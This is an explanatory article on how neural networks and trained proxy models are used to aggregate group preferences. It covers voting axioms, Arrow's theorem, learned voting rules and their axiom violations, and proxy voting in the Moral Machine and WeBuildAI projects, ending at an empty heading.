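# Neural Networks as Preference Aggregators in Collective Decisions

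## What does it mean for a neural network to aggregate preferences?

Preference aggregation is the task of turning what many people want into one choice for all of them. Elections, hiring committees, and friends choosing a restaurant all do this. The usual methods are simple procedures, such as counting first choices, holding a runoff, or adding up points. In recent years, researchers have begun to give parts of the task to neural networks, which are programs built from examples instead of written instructions. Some of these networks take in ballots and return a winner. Others predict how an absent person would have voted, write a statement for a divided group to endorse, propose a way of sharing money, or combine many people's ratings into a single score. All of these are *learned aggregators*, meaning trained models whose output represents the preferences of a group.

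Judging such a model takes some idea of what good aggregation would be, and that question is much older than computers.

### One set of ballots, three winners

Social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, starts from a preference profile: the list of every participant's preferences, usually rankings of the same options. A voting rule is a function that takes a profile and returns the winning option or options. Suppose 19 voters rank three options like this:

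| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 2 | B | A | C |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | A |

Plurality, the most widely used rule, counts only first places. A wins with 7, while B and C get 6 each. The Borda count gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot, so here a first place earns 2 points and a second place earns 1. B wins with 21 points, ahead of C with 20 and A with 16. A third approach compares the options two at a time. C beats A by 10 votes to 9 and beats B by 10 to 9, which makes C the Condorcet winner, the option that a majority prefers to each of the others.

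A is the hardest of the three to defend because it loses two-way votes to both B (12 to 7) and C. The debate over whether to choose B or C goes back to the eighteenth century, when Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet disagreed. Condorcet's case for C is that it is stable, because no challenger can defeat it head to head. Borda's case for B is that margins matter, and B beats A by five votes while C beats each rival by only one.

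The mathematician Donald Saari has added another argument for Borda, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* explains with a different electorate. Among the 19 voters here are two who rank A, C, B, two who rank C, B, A and two who rank B, A, C. Each option comes first, second and third equally often on these six ballots, so it seems fair to let them cancel out. Among the remaining 13 voters, B beats C by 7 to 6. C's majority over B therefore depended on six voters who, taken together, favoured no option. Defenders of Condorcet reply that majorities of actual voters should count, and the dispute is still open.

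A compromise system of points doesn't help either. If a first place is worth 1 point and a second place is worth *s* points, with *s* between 0 and 1, then A scores 7 + 2*s*, B scores 6 + 9*s* and C scores 6 + 8*s*. A wins if *s* is below one seventh, B wins if it is above, and C never wins, so whoever sets *s* picks the winner. The American Mathematical Society's *Voting and Elections* gives a more extreme example, in which five methods of counting the same 55 ballots elect five different candidates. The ballots don't determine which rule to use, so somebody has to choose it on other grounds.

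### Axioms, and what Arrow proved

Theorists compare rules by which axioms, or precise requirements, they meet. Five axioms matter most for learned aggregators. Their formulations here follow *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (Hornischer and Terzopoulou, 2025). *P* denotes a profile and *F*(*P*) the set of winners.

- Anonymity: swapping voters' names never changes the result, so $F(\pi(P)) = F(P)$ for every reshuffling $\pi$ of the voters.
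- Neutrality: renaming the options renames the winners in the same way and changes nothing else, so $F(\sigma(P)) = \sigma(F(P))$ for every renaming $\sigma$.
- The Pareto principle: if every voter ranks *x* above *y*, then *y* does not win.
- The Condorcet principle: if a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only winner.
- Independence: if *x* wins and *y* loses, then *y* still does not win in any other profile where each voter orders *x* and *y* the same way as before.

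Independence is the condition that causes problems, though it seems harmless. Suppose that, in the 19-voter example, the two voters who rank B, A, C move A to the bottom of their ballots. Every voter still orders B and C as before, yet under the Borda count C gains two points and overtakes B, 22 to 21. Hornischer and Terzopoulou note that every standard rule they examine satisfies anonymity, neutrality and Pareto on all profiles, but each violates independence on at least one.

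Kenneth Arrow showed that this is no accident. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, when there are more than two options, no procedure for turning people's rankings into a group ranking can meet five conditions at once. The procedure must work for any combination of individual rankings, always produce a proper ranking without cycles, and respect unanimous preferences. It must have no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always become the group's. And it must order any two options by looking only at how people order those two.

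Suppose three voters rank three options as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Pairwise majority voting can therefore produce a cycle instead of a consistent ranking, even though it meets Arrow's other conditions.

The theorem applies to neural networks too, because a trained network is a function from profiles to results, and the theorem covers every such function, including those nobody could write down. The same three ballots create a more practical problem for software that must always name exactly one winner. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A produces the same three ballots, cast by different voters. Neutrality requires the winner to change with the names, but anonymity requires it to stay the same, so a network that never declares a tie must violate one or the other.

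Arrow's theorem still leaves several ways to aggregate preferences. It assumes that people might hold any preferences at all, and often they don't. If everyone judges the options along a single scale, such as cost or temperature, and likes them less the further they lie from a personal favourite, then majority voting among an odd number of people always produces a consistent ranking, with the median voter's favourite on top. The theorem also assumes that people submit only rankings. If they submit grades instead ("good", "acceptable", "terrible"), ordering the options by median grade satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, suitably restated, provided people mean the same thing by each grade. Other methods give up independence, as the Borda count does, or measure how strongly people feel on a scale that allows comparison between them.

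The theorem also doesn't establish how often a rule must fail. A network can therefore be trained to satisfy an axiom as often as possible on the profiles likely to occur. Hornischer and Terzopoulou accordingly score a rule by the share of sampled profiles on which it meets each axiom. The room for improvement may be small. They cite earlier work on elections with three voters and three options, where anonymous rules satisfied independence between 1.3% and 25.5% of the time.

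None of this arises with two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is then the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, respects unanimity, and breaks a tie in favor of an option that gains support.

### What a network does with a ballot

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes numbers as input, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple operation such as replacing negatives with zero, and repeats this over several layers to produce a few output numbers.

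Ballots therefore have to become numbers. Hornischer and Terzopoulou write each option as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking which option it is. With three options, a ballot takes nine numbers, and the 19 voters above take 171. The network outputs one score per option. A standard formula converts each score to a probability, and every option above 50% counts as a winner. Their simplest network, for elections with up to 55 voters and five options, has 193,285 weights.

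Training sets the network's weights. Anil and Bao (2021) describe the process in *Learning to Elect*. A program generates an electorate by assigning each simulated voter some degree of liking for each candidate, and derives the ballots from those preferences. It then computes the target answer, which is either the winner under an existing rule or the candidate who would bring the most welfare by some chosen measure. The network receives only the ballots and produces its own answer. A loss function compares the two answers and gives a number that is large when they differ and small when they agree. The program calculates how a slight change in each weight would change that number, then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. Anil and Bao ran 320,000 of these steps on 64 elections each, or about 20 million simulated elections per network. The trained networks copied plurality and Borda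 almost perfectly, but copied rules built on pairwise contests less well.

The target answer depends on which rule the designer chooses. For the 19 voters, it is A under plurality and B under Borda, and the same network will learn either. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of this field, describes loss functions in general as implicit aggregation rules.

That holds even where nobody thinks of the task as voting. Suppose five people grade three proposals from 0 to 4, and an engineer wants a model that predicts one typical grade for each proposal. Proposal A gets 4, 4, 2, 2, 1; B gets 3, 3, 0, 3, 0; C gets 1, 2, 3, 4, 2. (The Stanford Encyclopedia's survey of voting methods uses these grades to compare two voting rules.) If the loss is the squared error, the best prediction is the mean, and A ranks first with 2.6. If the loss is the absolute error, the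 best prediction is the median, and B ranks first with 3. Yet three of the five people grade C above both of the others. An engineer who uses squared error by default has therefore chosen a voting rule without noticing.

Designers can also build an axiom into the network's structure. In one design that Anil and Bao test, the network encodes each ballot separately, adds the codes together and works only from the total. The total doesn't depend on the order of the ballots, so the network always satisfies anonymity. Hornischer and Terzopoulou instead use a penalty, shuffling the voters during training and raising the loss whenever the output changes. This discourages violations but doesn't rule them out, and An and Du warn that such soft constraints can fail silently.

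A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a large neural network that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. It is appealing for group decisions because people can put their views in their own words. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, a study of tools for finding common ground, treat this as the distinctly new capability, since polls and ballots confine people to options someone else has written. However, all five axioms assume a fixed list of options, and an open discussion has no such list until someone draws one up.

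### Five places for a trained model

The most direct use of a trained model is as the voting rule, which takes ballots as input and outputs a winner. Anil and Bao's networks work this way, as does the design in *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (2026). That design satisfies anonymity and neutrality, handles any number of candidates, and pairs the voting network with a second network that models strategic voters.

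A model can instead supply the ballots by predicting what each person would choose. Such a model is called a proxy or digital twin. *Habermolt* (2026), a report on a public platform where AI agents deliberate for their users, distinguishes this from the more familiar use of AI as a mediator among people who are all present. A mediator still needs everyone's time, whereas a representative can take part when its user cannot. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) similarly distinguishes assistants from representatives, and points out that the decisions involved are subjective and have no ground truth. A proxy's vote can therefore be wrong only by misrepresenting what its user would choose.

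Language models can also draft a group statement, a text that members with different views could all endorse. Systems that do this tend to perform the other roles too. In the versions that Revel and Pénigaud describe, language models write several candidate statements, act as proxy models by predicting how each participant would rate each one, and then apply a voting rule to the predicted ratings to select among them.

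A network can design a rule for a group to follow. Hornischer and Terzopoulou mention an experiment by Koster and colleagues, who had people play an investment game and trained a network to find a way of redistributing the proceeds that most players would support. The resulting policy applies across many games, whereas a voting network returns the winner of a single election.

Ratings are the remaining way for preferences to enter a network, and the easiest to overlook. Companies that build language models ask many people which of two answers is better, then train a reward model to give every possible answer a single numerical score. Because the raters disagree, this training aggregates their preferences. An and Du report findings that the common training method amounts to a Borda count, even when its designers meant to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

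### Advising, drafting, deciding

Models with the same role can have different amounts of power. A committee could run a Borda-trained network before a meeting to see where opinion lies, then vote by hand. The model is then an adviser, and if a bad output gives members a false impression, they may still correct it. The committee could instead let the model decide by adopting its output as the result, with no further vote. Drafting falls between the two, because the model supplies the text or the options and people accept, amend or reject them.

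Revel and Pénigaud want these tools used only to advise. They compare a good synthesis of opinion to a compass, which shows possible directions, and they count binding decisions among the "dangerously misguided uses". They also worry, rightly, about overreliance. If a committee has adopted the network's suggestion at every meeting for a year, the network is in effect making the decisions, even if its output is still officially advice.

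A model that drafts options for a group can influence the outcome even when people keep the final vote, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of voting methods suggests. Three voters rank four candidates: B, D, C, A; then A, B, D, C; then C, A, B, D. A chair who wants D can first put A against B, which A wins, then C against A, which C wins, and finally D against C, which D wins. Everyone votes honestly and each winner has a real majority, but the group ends up with D even though all three voters prefer B, which they eliminated in the first vote. A model that chooses which drafts reach the group, and in what order, has the same power as the chair, even if nobody meant to grant it. *Agora* (2026), a paper on AI personas for practising consensus-finding, cites a list of eleven possible uses of AI in citizens' assemblies that includes support for setting the agenda.

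Reward models are at the far end of the scale. The people who compare a language model's answers are doing a rating job and do not think of themselves as voting. The scores derived from their comparisons shape what the model writes for everyone who uses it, and the raters cannot later vote to reject the result.

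## Can a neural network learn a voting rule and respect its principles?

Acting as the voting rule is the easiest of these roles to study, because a researcher can generate any number of elections, compute the correct winner of each, and count how often a network agrees. But high agreement doesn't guarantee that the network respects the rule's principles. Plurality treats all voters and all options alike in every election, while a network that matches it in 95 elections out of 100 might not. That guarantee is a large part of why groups use a fixed rule.

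### The pull towards Borda

In an early experiment, reported in *Neural networks would ‘vote’ according to Borda’s Rule*, Burka, Puppe and colleagues (2016) trained very small networks on elections with 7, 9 or 11 voters and three to five options. The target was the Condorcet, Borda or plurality winner, depending on the run. Oddly, the output nearly always matched the Borda count best, whatever the target. With five options and 11 voters, networks trained on plurality winners picked a plurality winner 72% of the time and a Borda winner 94% of the time.

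The networks may have come closest to Borda because its scores are easy for them to compute. Burka and colleagues encoded each ballot as a list of pairwise comparisons, with a 1 wherever the voter prefers *x* to *y*. An option's Borda score is the number of these comparisons that it wins across all ballots, so a network can compute it as a weighted sum of its inputs, which is a basic operation in neural networks. The researchers raise this possibility and warn against treating their result as an argument for Borda. Scarce training data also contributed. A later version of the study, which Hornischer and Terzopoulou summarise, found that networks trained on Condorcet winners came closest to Borda with up to 1,000 training examples. With more examples, they came closest to the Copeland rule, which elects the option that wins the most pairwise contests.

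Anil and Bao used far more data and networks of about 10 million weights. Their best networks matched Borda 99% of the time but Copeland at most 83% of the time. Three of their four designs ignore the order of the voters, which is fairer and also lets the network accept any number of ballots. After training on elections with fewer than 100 voters, these designs still found the Borda winner in 95% to 99% of elections with 150 to 199 voters. A conventional network has a fixed number of inputs and cannot take the extra ballots. Accuracy was also higher on real rankings of sushi, films and puzzles than on the synthetic elections, probably because the synthetic ones were closer contests.

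They also trained networks to identify, from the ballots alone, the candidate with the highest total welfare. In one type of simulated electorate, the best network picked this candidate 69% of the time, compared with 56% for Borda and 42% for plurality. This is the most attractive result in this early work because it goes beyond imitating an existing formula. But it depends on the simulation, which needs assumptions about how strongly voters feel about the candidates they rank.

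### How axiomatic deep voting works

Hornischer and Terzopoulou object that this earlier work measured accuracy without checking whether the networks reached correct results for the right reasons. Their method, axiomatic deep voting, also scores how well a network satisfies the axioms.

The program first turns the ballots into numbers, using the rows of zeros with a single 1 described earlier. The input has a fixed size, so the program fills unused places with zeros when an election has fewer voters or options than the maximum. The maximum was 77 voters and seven options in the imitation experiment and 55 voters and five options in the others. Numbering the options 0, 1, 2 and so on worked badly, presumably because this makes option 4 count as more than option 1.

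The numbers then go into one of three kinds of network:

- A fully connected network (a multi-layer perceptron) reads the whole profile as one long row of numbers.
- A convolutional network, a design that engineers usually apply to images, treats the profile as a picture in which each option has its own colour. It scans for patterns down each ballot and then across ballots at the same rank.
- A word-embedding classifier treats each complete ranking as a word and the profile as a sentence. It converts every ranking to a list of numbers, averages the lists, and works from the average, so it satisfies anonymity by design.

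A network could leave every option below the 50% threshold for winning, so training on axioms includes a penalty for this.

Training on an axiom takes some translation. An axiom either holds on a profile or fails, and a tiny change in the weights usually leaves that verdict as it was, so the training program has no slope to follow. Hornischer and Terzopoulou therefore replace each axiom with a quantity that shrinks gradually to zero as the network comes closer to satisfying it. For anonymity the quantity is

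$$L_A(f_w, P) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\Big(f_w(e(P)),\; f_w(e(\pi_r(P)))\Big)$$

Here $f_w$ is the network with weights $w$, $e(P)$ is the profile in numerical form, and $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N$ are random reshufflings of the voters. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one output differs from another, which is zero when they are the same. The formula compares the network's output on the original ballots with its output on each reshuffled set and averages the differences. For every pair of alternatives where all voters rank *a* above *b*, the Pareto loss adds the probability that the network gives to *b*.

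In the final evaluation, the axioms are again pass or fail. The program draws 400 profiles to which an axiom applies and reports the share that pass. A profile passes on anonymity if the result stays consistent under 50 random reshufflings of the voters, and on neutrality if it stays consistent under 50 random renamings of the options. The researchers ran all the experiments on four models of an electorate, from one in which all rankings are equally likely to one in which voters favour the options nearest to them on a two-dimensional map.

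### Accurate copies that break the axioms

The method was first used to imitate existing rules. Each kind of network learned plurality, Borda and Copeland from examples and copied them accurately, especially plurality, but was much worse at treating options alike. The word-embedding classifier trained on plurality lost 4.6% in accuracy relative to the real rule and 19.5% in neutrality. In roughly one profile out of five, some relabelling of the options changed which one won. The other two designs also lost heavily on anonymity.

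The networks' compliance with the principles fell unevenly. Every network satisfied the Pareto principle perfectly, and a few did better than the rules they copied. One elected the Condorcet winner in 79.75% of the elections that had one, compared with 73.25% for the rule it copied.

Hornischer and Terzopoulou point out that the neutrality test is stricter than the accuracy test, which makes the lower neutrality figure less alarming. A profile counts as accurate if the network gets one answer right, but it counts as neutral only if the network passes a check for each of 50 renamings. Their point can be extended. If each answer had an independent 4.6% chance of being wrong, a profile would pass 50 distinct checks less than 10% of the time, whereas about 80% of profiles passed. Small elections have few distinct renamings, which explains part of the gap, but the errors must also cluster in a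 minority of profiles. Those are probably the close elections, where the choice of rule matters most.

An obvious remedy is to train the network on examples of neutrality. If A wins an election in the training set, researchers can add a copy in which A and B have swapped names and B wins. Hornischer and Terzopoulou tried this in two ways. In one, they trained a network briefly on ordinary elections and then continued with either renamed copies or the same number of fresh elections. In the other, they mixed fresh and renamed elections in every batch and varied the proportion.

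Neither approach reliably improved neutrality, so an option could still lose because of its label. When the proportion of fresh elections made a difference, using only fresh elections almost always gave the best results. The renamed copies did reduce the need for fresh data, since two of the three designs stayed about as accurate when only 10% of their training elections were fresh. That would help a group with few real ballots to train on.

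### Building the symmetry in

Training on examples doesn't reliably teach a network symmetry, so the alternative is to build one that cannot violate it. Symmetry among voters takes little computation, because the network can average or add up the encoded ballots in a single pass, as the word-embedding classifier and some of Anil and Bao's designs do.

Options are harder, because the output has to change along with the names. One solution is to run the same network on every possible renaming of the options, translate each result back into the original names, and average the scores:

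$$\bar f(P) = \frac{1}{m!}\sum_{\sigma} \sigma^{-1}\big(f(\sigma(P))\big)$$

The sum covers all $m!$ ways of renaming $m$ options. Renaming the options in *P* beforehand only changes the order of the $m!$ runs, so each option keeps its averaged score under its new name. Neutrality therefore holds on every profile, however badly the underlying network performs.

The network must run once for every way of renaming the options. Five options need 120 runs, which is trivial on a modern computer, but seven need 5,040 and ten need more than 3.6 million. Doing the same for voters is infeasible, since 55 voters can be ordered in about $10^{73}$ ways. For the designs that don't already ignore voter order, Hornischer and Terzopoulou sampled 12 renamings, with 10 reshufflings of the voters for each. The fully connected network still failed anonymity on about 10% of profiles and neutrality on about 13%.

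The network in *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* avoids the repeated runs. It represents the election as a graph, uses only operations for which reordering the nodes reorders the outputs in the same way, and leaves out the voters' nodes when it reads off the result. This structure gives it both symmetries, but a group that needs a single winner still needs another way to break ties like the three-ballot cycle.

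Another way to treat voters symmetrically is to summarize their ballots before giving them to the network. *DeepVoting* (Matone, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2024) does this with small tables. One records how many voters put each candidate in each position, another how many prefer each candidate to each other one, and a third only which candidate wins each pairwise contest. The tables don't depend on who cast which ballot, and they stay the same size however many people vote. With 11 candidates, about 100,000 weights were enough, whereas earlier networks had millions.

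Given the table of pairwise winners, these networks copied Copeland perfectly, compared with 83% for Anil and Bao's best design. The comparison somewhat favors the newer method, because Matone and colleagues tested on elections of one fixed size, while Anil and Bao's ranged from 2 to 29 candidates. Copeland is also easy to compute from a table of pairwise winners, since it only requires adding up the rows. The table of pairwise vote counts contains everything needed to find the Copeland winner too, but the network trained on it was right only 8.7% of the time, about as often as guessing among 11 candidates. Evidently, a network may not learn to use the information it needs even when the input contains it.

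Matone and colleagues give further evidence that a neural network's copy of a voting rule can lose the rule's desirable properties. They tested participation, the axiom that no voter should get a better result by abstaining. Plurality satisfies it, but their near-perfect copy of plurality did not. They then retrained all their networks with an added penalty for rewarding abstention. The measured violation fell to zero for every rule, and the copy of Copeland barely moved away from the original.

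That zero comes from 1,056 test profiles. Matone and colleagues cite a proof that no rule can always elect the Condorcet winner and also satisfy participation when there are at least 4 candidates and 12 voters. Their elections had 11 candidates, so the conflict probably now occurs in profiles that the test didn't contain. That could still be a real improvement, but readers could mistake the zero for a guarantee.

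### Training on axioms alone

If imitating a voting rule produces networks that violate its principles, networks can instead be trained without a rule to imitate. In their last experiment, Hornischer and Terzopoulou gave the networks no correct winners and trained them only to reduce the axiom losses. Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect score, so they aimed to get as close as possible. The table gives the percentage of profiles on which each rule or network satisfied each axiom when all rankings were equally likely. It omits the Pareto principle, which every rule and network always satisfied, but the average includes it.

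| Rule or network | Average of all five | Independence | Condorcet | Neutrality | Anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Voting | 88.6 | 43.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Word-embedding classifier, averaged over renamings | 87.6 | 41.2 | 96.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Borda | 86.5 | 37.2 | 95.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Plurality | 81.8 | 28.5 | 80.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Word-embedding classifier | 81.7 | 41.8 | 94.2 | 72.5 | 100 |
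| Fully connected network | 77.1 | 39.5 | 92.5 | 75.8 | 77.8 |

Stable Voting is a recent rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one and otherwise uses the margins of the pairwise contests to pick a winner. It scored highest of the 16 known rules compared. The averaged word-embedding classifier finished one point behind it and one point ahead of Borda. Without the averaging, the classifier scored slightly below plurality, so most of its success came from a symmetry that the designers imposed and training had failed to produce.

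The averages also make the comparison look broader than it is, because every known rule in it gets a perfect score for anonymity, neutrality and Pareto. Only Condorcet and independence separate the good performers, and independence is hard to measure. Checking it means sampling from an enormous number of altered profiles, and the results vary from one check to the next. When the researchers repeated the check five times and averaged the results, the network's independence score was 45.9, up from 41.2 in the single check, and the network moved ahead of Stable Voting overall, 88.5 to 88.1. It also led for voters on a two-dimensional map but trailed for the other two kinds of electorate, so the two seem about equal.

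After 20,000 further training steps, the network elected the Condorcet winner in every test profile that had one, but its independence score fell from 46 to 38.5. When the researchers added independence to the training goals in a later round, the score dropped to 31.8 instead of rising. An and Du warn that measured axiom satisfaction can diverge sharply from the training objective.

Still, the network had learned a new rule. Hornischer and Terzopoulou report that it chose a different set of winners from each known rule at least 9.3% of the time, though their table gives 9% for the closest rule, Black's. Established rules differ from one another by similar amounts. Borda and Copeland, for example, disagree on about 14% of the same profiles. Where the network differed from a known rule, it usually just added or dropped a tied winner. The learned rule is therefore only a modest departure from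 existing ones, which the researchers suggest may already be close to the best achievable.

### The voter in the profile where the axiom fails

An average satisfaction rate is calculated over many elections, so it doesn't show whether the network respected a principle in the one election a voter takes part in. If the network violates neutrality on that profile, the voter's favourite may have lost because of its position in the input, and the network's success on other profiles does not make up for that.

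Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2026), in *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, make the best case for averages. Traditional theory asks only whether a rule ever violates an axiom, so it treats a rule that fails once in a million elections like one that fails every other time. They count failures instead. For a set of axioms $\mathcal{A}$ and a set of profiles $\mathcal{P}$, their axiom violation rate is

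$$\mathrm{AVR}(F, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{A}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{A \in \mathcal{A}}\sum_{P \in \mathcal{P}} A(P, F(P))$$

where $A(P, F(P))$ is 1 if the rule's choice violates axiom *A* on profile *P* and 0 otherwise.

They applied this to rules that elect a committee, using 50 voters, five to seven candidates and 13 axioms. For each training profile, a program searched every possible committee for the one that broke the fewest axioms, and the network learned to predict it. With seven candidates, the network's violation rate was 0.017, compared with 0.021 for Borda, the best of the known rules, and 0.237 for a random committee. The lowest possible rate was 0.009.

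This defence works for an axiom like independence. Every reasonable rule violates it on some profiles, so no rule can protect every voter, and making those profiles rare is a sensible goal. The defence fails for anonymity and neutrality because a group can satisfy both on every profile by adding up ballots by hand. A network that satisfies them 80% of the time loses that guarantee and gains nothing in return. Both axioms should be fixed requirements of the design and left out of any average.

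The average violation rate also doesn't show which voters the violations affect. Caiata and colleagues break the rates down by axiom, and the network's lead over Borda comes mostly from the committee version of the Condorcet principle. Under this axiom, if there is a committee whose every member beats every outsider head to head, the rule must choose it. The network violated it 1.5% of the time and Borda 12.5%. On three axioms that protect cohesive groups of voters, the network did worse than Borda. One is Dummett's condition, which requires that if a large enough group agrees on its top candidates, those candidates should get seats. The network violated it 6.1% of the time and Borda 4.4%. The single transferable vote, an older method designed for proportional results, never violated it, so members of a minority would have good reason to prefer that method even though its overall violation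 rate was a mediocre 0.048.

Any such rate also depends on which elections the researchers sampled. Caiata and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of synthetic electorates and then tested them on real ballots, where the violation rate was 0.102. That is far lower than the 0.303 for random committees, but six times the rate on synthetic electorates. Anil and Bao also caution against relying on learned rules before studying their worst cases.

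A group doesn't have to rely on the network's average performance, because it can check its own election. It can tell from the ballots whether the result respects the Condorcet and Pareto principles. Checking neutrality with five options takes 120 runs, one for each order in which the options can be listed. If any run gives a different winner, the group can fall back on an ordinary voting rule. The group can't check independence this way, because that principle also concerns ballots that nobody cast.

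Even if a network passed every check, the losers still wouldn't know why they lost. Hornischer and Terzopoulou give an eight-voter profile on which their best network disagrees with all the known rules. Option *a* comes first on three ballots and second on two, while *b* comes first on one and second on five. Four voters prefer *a* to *b* and four prefer *b* to *a*. Borda elects *b* by 21 points to 20. Copeland also elects *b*, which beats a third option, *e*, by five votes to three, while *a* only ties with *e*. The network elects *a*, with a score of 0.51 against 0.49 for *b*. That choice is defensible, but the only explanation available to supporters of *b* is that *a* scored above the threshold and *b* scored below it.

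Matone and colleagues concede that programming a known rule may be better in many cases, and they see more promise in systems such as recommenders, where people may accept less explanation. Caiata and colleagues tried a compromise, using a computer search to adjust the points that a Borda-style rule gives for each position on the ballot. The search reliably found versions that violated the axioms slightly less often than Borda itself. Each resulting rule is a short list of numbers that any voter can use to recount the election.

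## Can models of people vote in their place?

The networks in the last section replaced the voting rule, but people still filled in the ballots. Virtual democracy keeps an ordinary rule, such as the Borda count, and uses trained models to fill in the ballots. A program fits a proxy model for each person to some of that person's past choices. Whenever a decision comes up, every proxy ranks the options, and the rule finds a winner from these predicted rankings. The Habermas Machine, a system for drafting group statements, chooses among its drafts in much the same way.

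The main attraction of letting models vote is that people don't have to vote every time. Kahng, Lee and colleagues point out in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (2019) that most people can give a sensible opinion on a wide range of questions. But an organisation that makes a hundred small decisions a day can't hold a hundred elections. Whether or not a predicted vote counts as participation, the models' votes should at least produce the same result as a real election would have.

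### A million voters in one model

In an early example, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used data from the Moral Machine website. The site asks visitors to choose between two bad outcomes for a car whose brakes have failed, such as hitting a wall and killing the passengers or swerving and killing a pedestrian. About 1.3 million people had made 18 million comparisons, roughly 14 each.

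The program describes every outcome by its features, including the number of victims and their ages. A proxy gives each feature a weight, and the weighted sum is the outcome's utility for that person. Because people don't always answer consistently, the model adds random noise to each utility. The probability that person *i* prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* is then

$$\Pr(x \succ_i y) = \Phi\big(\beta_i^\top x - \beta_i^\top y\big)$$

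where $\beta_i$ is the person's list of weights and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Outcomes with equal utility each get 50%, and a gap of 1 gives the better outcome 84%. Training adjusts the weights until these probabilities fit the person's answers.

Querying 1.3 million proxies would take too long for a car in traffic, so Noothigattu and colleagues merged them in advance into one summary model. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) describes averaging everyone's weights as the usual way to do this. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that once the proxies are merged, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. The option with the highest utility in the summary model wins, or at least ties, under any anonymous and neutral rule that never harms an option when voters rank it higher, such as plurality, Borda or Copeland.

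The voting rules agree here because the summary model replaces a varied electorate with random scatter around one set of weights. With real ballots, they can elect different winners, as the 19 voters at the start showed. Averaging can also overturn a majority. Suppose two outcomes differ in a single feature, and 60 people give that feature a weight of 1 while 40 give it a weight of −2. The 60 would vote for the outcome with the feature, but the average weight is −0.2, so the summary model scores that outcome lower. In this kind of model, people whose answers follow a feature more consistently have larger weights, so they influence the average more than people who hesitate. Kahng and colleagues, who include two members of the original team, acknowledge that the summary may significantly reduce accuracy.

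Noothigattu and colleagues intended their method only for cases where all technical means of avoiding a crash have failed and the law doesn't settle the matter. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* reuses the Moral Machine data, with one model for each country acting as a voter, and warns that its results don't show that such models are fit for real applications.

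### Deciding who gets the food

A smaller project kept the individual proxies and let each one vote. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to charities. Employees chose the recipient of each donation by hand, and 20% of the charities received 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest charity reduces driving, but donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so less food reaches the people who need it most.

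The 23 participants were three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six people from donor organisations. A couple who took part together counted as one participant. All but one were white. The people who eat the food did not take part, partly because 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them. Charity staff spoke on their behalf.

Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions, choosing between two randomly generated recipients. Eight factors described each choice, including travel time, the poverty rate in the area, and the number of weeks since the last donation. The researchers fitted the same kind of weighted sum as in the Moral Machine work, and also tried neural networks, which predicted less accurately. In a second session, participants wrote their own scoring rule by assigning points to each factor. Later they answered 50 new questions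 and compared the predictions of the weighted sum and their own rule without knowing which was which.

Of the 15 people who completed the sessions, ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule. For the 14 with full results, the learned models matched an average of 83% of the fresh answers and the handwritten rules matched 78%. Accuracy varied widely from person to person. The learned model was right 94% of the time for one charity worker but only 56% for one volunteer, barely better than a coin toss. That volunteer's handwritten rule was right 80% of the time.

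People didn't always prefer the more accurate model. A shelter director chose his own rule, which was 76% accurate, over a learned model that was 90% accurate, because he thought policy should come from principles and distrusted his own case-by-case answers. An employee found that comparing cases made her think about travel time, while writing a rule made her think about poverty and income. The two methods drew out different preferences from her, and the accuracy percentages measure agreement only with the preferences expressed in the comparisons.

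The researchers combined the proxies' rankings using a Borda count with unequal votes. Nearly all the participants wanted influence to depend on a person's role. On average, they gave 46% of it to employees, 24% to recipients, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Each group's share is divided equally among its members, so one employee's proxy gets about 15 votes out of 100 and one donor's proxy about two. The group therefore deliberately gave up anonymity, in the sense of treating all voters alike. The final ranking used all 23 proxies, including those of eight people who had left before the session in which participants checked their models.

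The software shows the 12 highest-ranked charities, with their Borda scores and their average rank in each group, to a dispatcher, who then chooses one. In a test on 1,760 past donations, *WeBuildAI* reports that always following the top recommendation would have given the least-served half of the charities about 20% of donations, up from 5%. The median trip would have fallen from 6.15 miles to 5.5, and more food would have gone to poorer areas. This is good evidence for using some algorithm, because dispatchers tended to pick charities they had used recently. It is weaker evidence for voting by proxy, since one manager might have done as well with a sensible formula using the same factors. Choosing charities at random spread donations even more evenly, but didn't favour poorer areas.

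Afterwards, every participant said that they trusted the algorithm more, and that it seemed fairer, because the organisation had been open to several groups. Almost all were glad that a human dispatcher still made the final decision. One volunteer, however, trusted 412 Food Rescue less because its employees' models gave little weight to poverty and access to food. She also couldn't tell whether other people had put as much effort into their models as she had. Another participant called the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers, which would be hard to reproduce in a larger system.

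### Why Borda tolerates prediction errors

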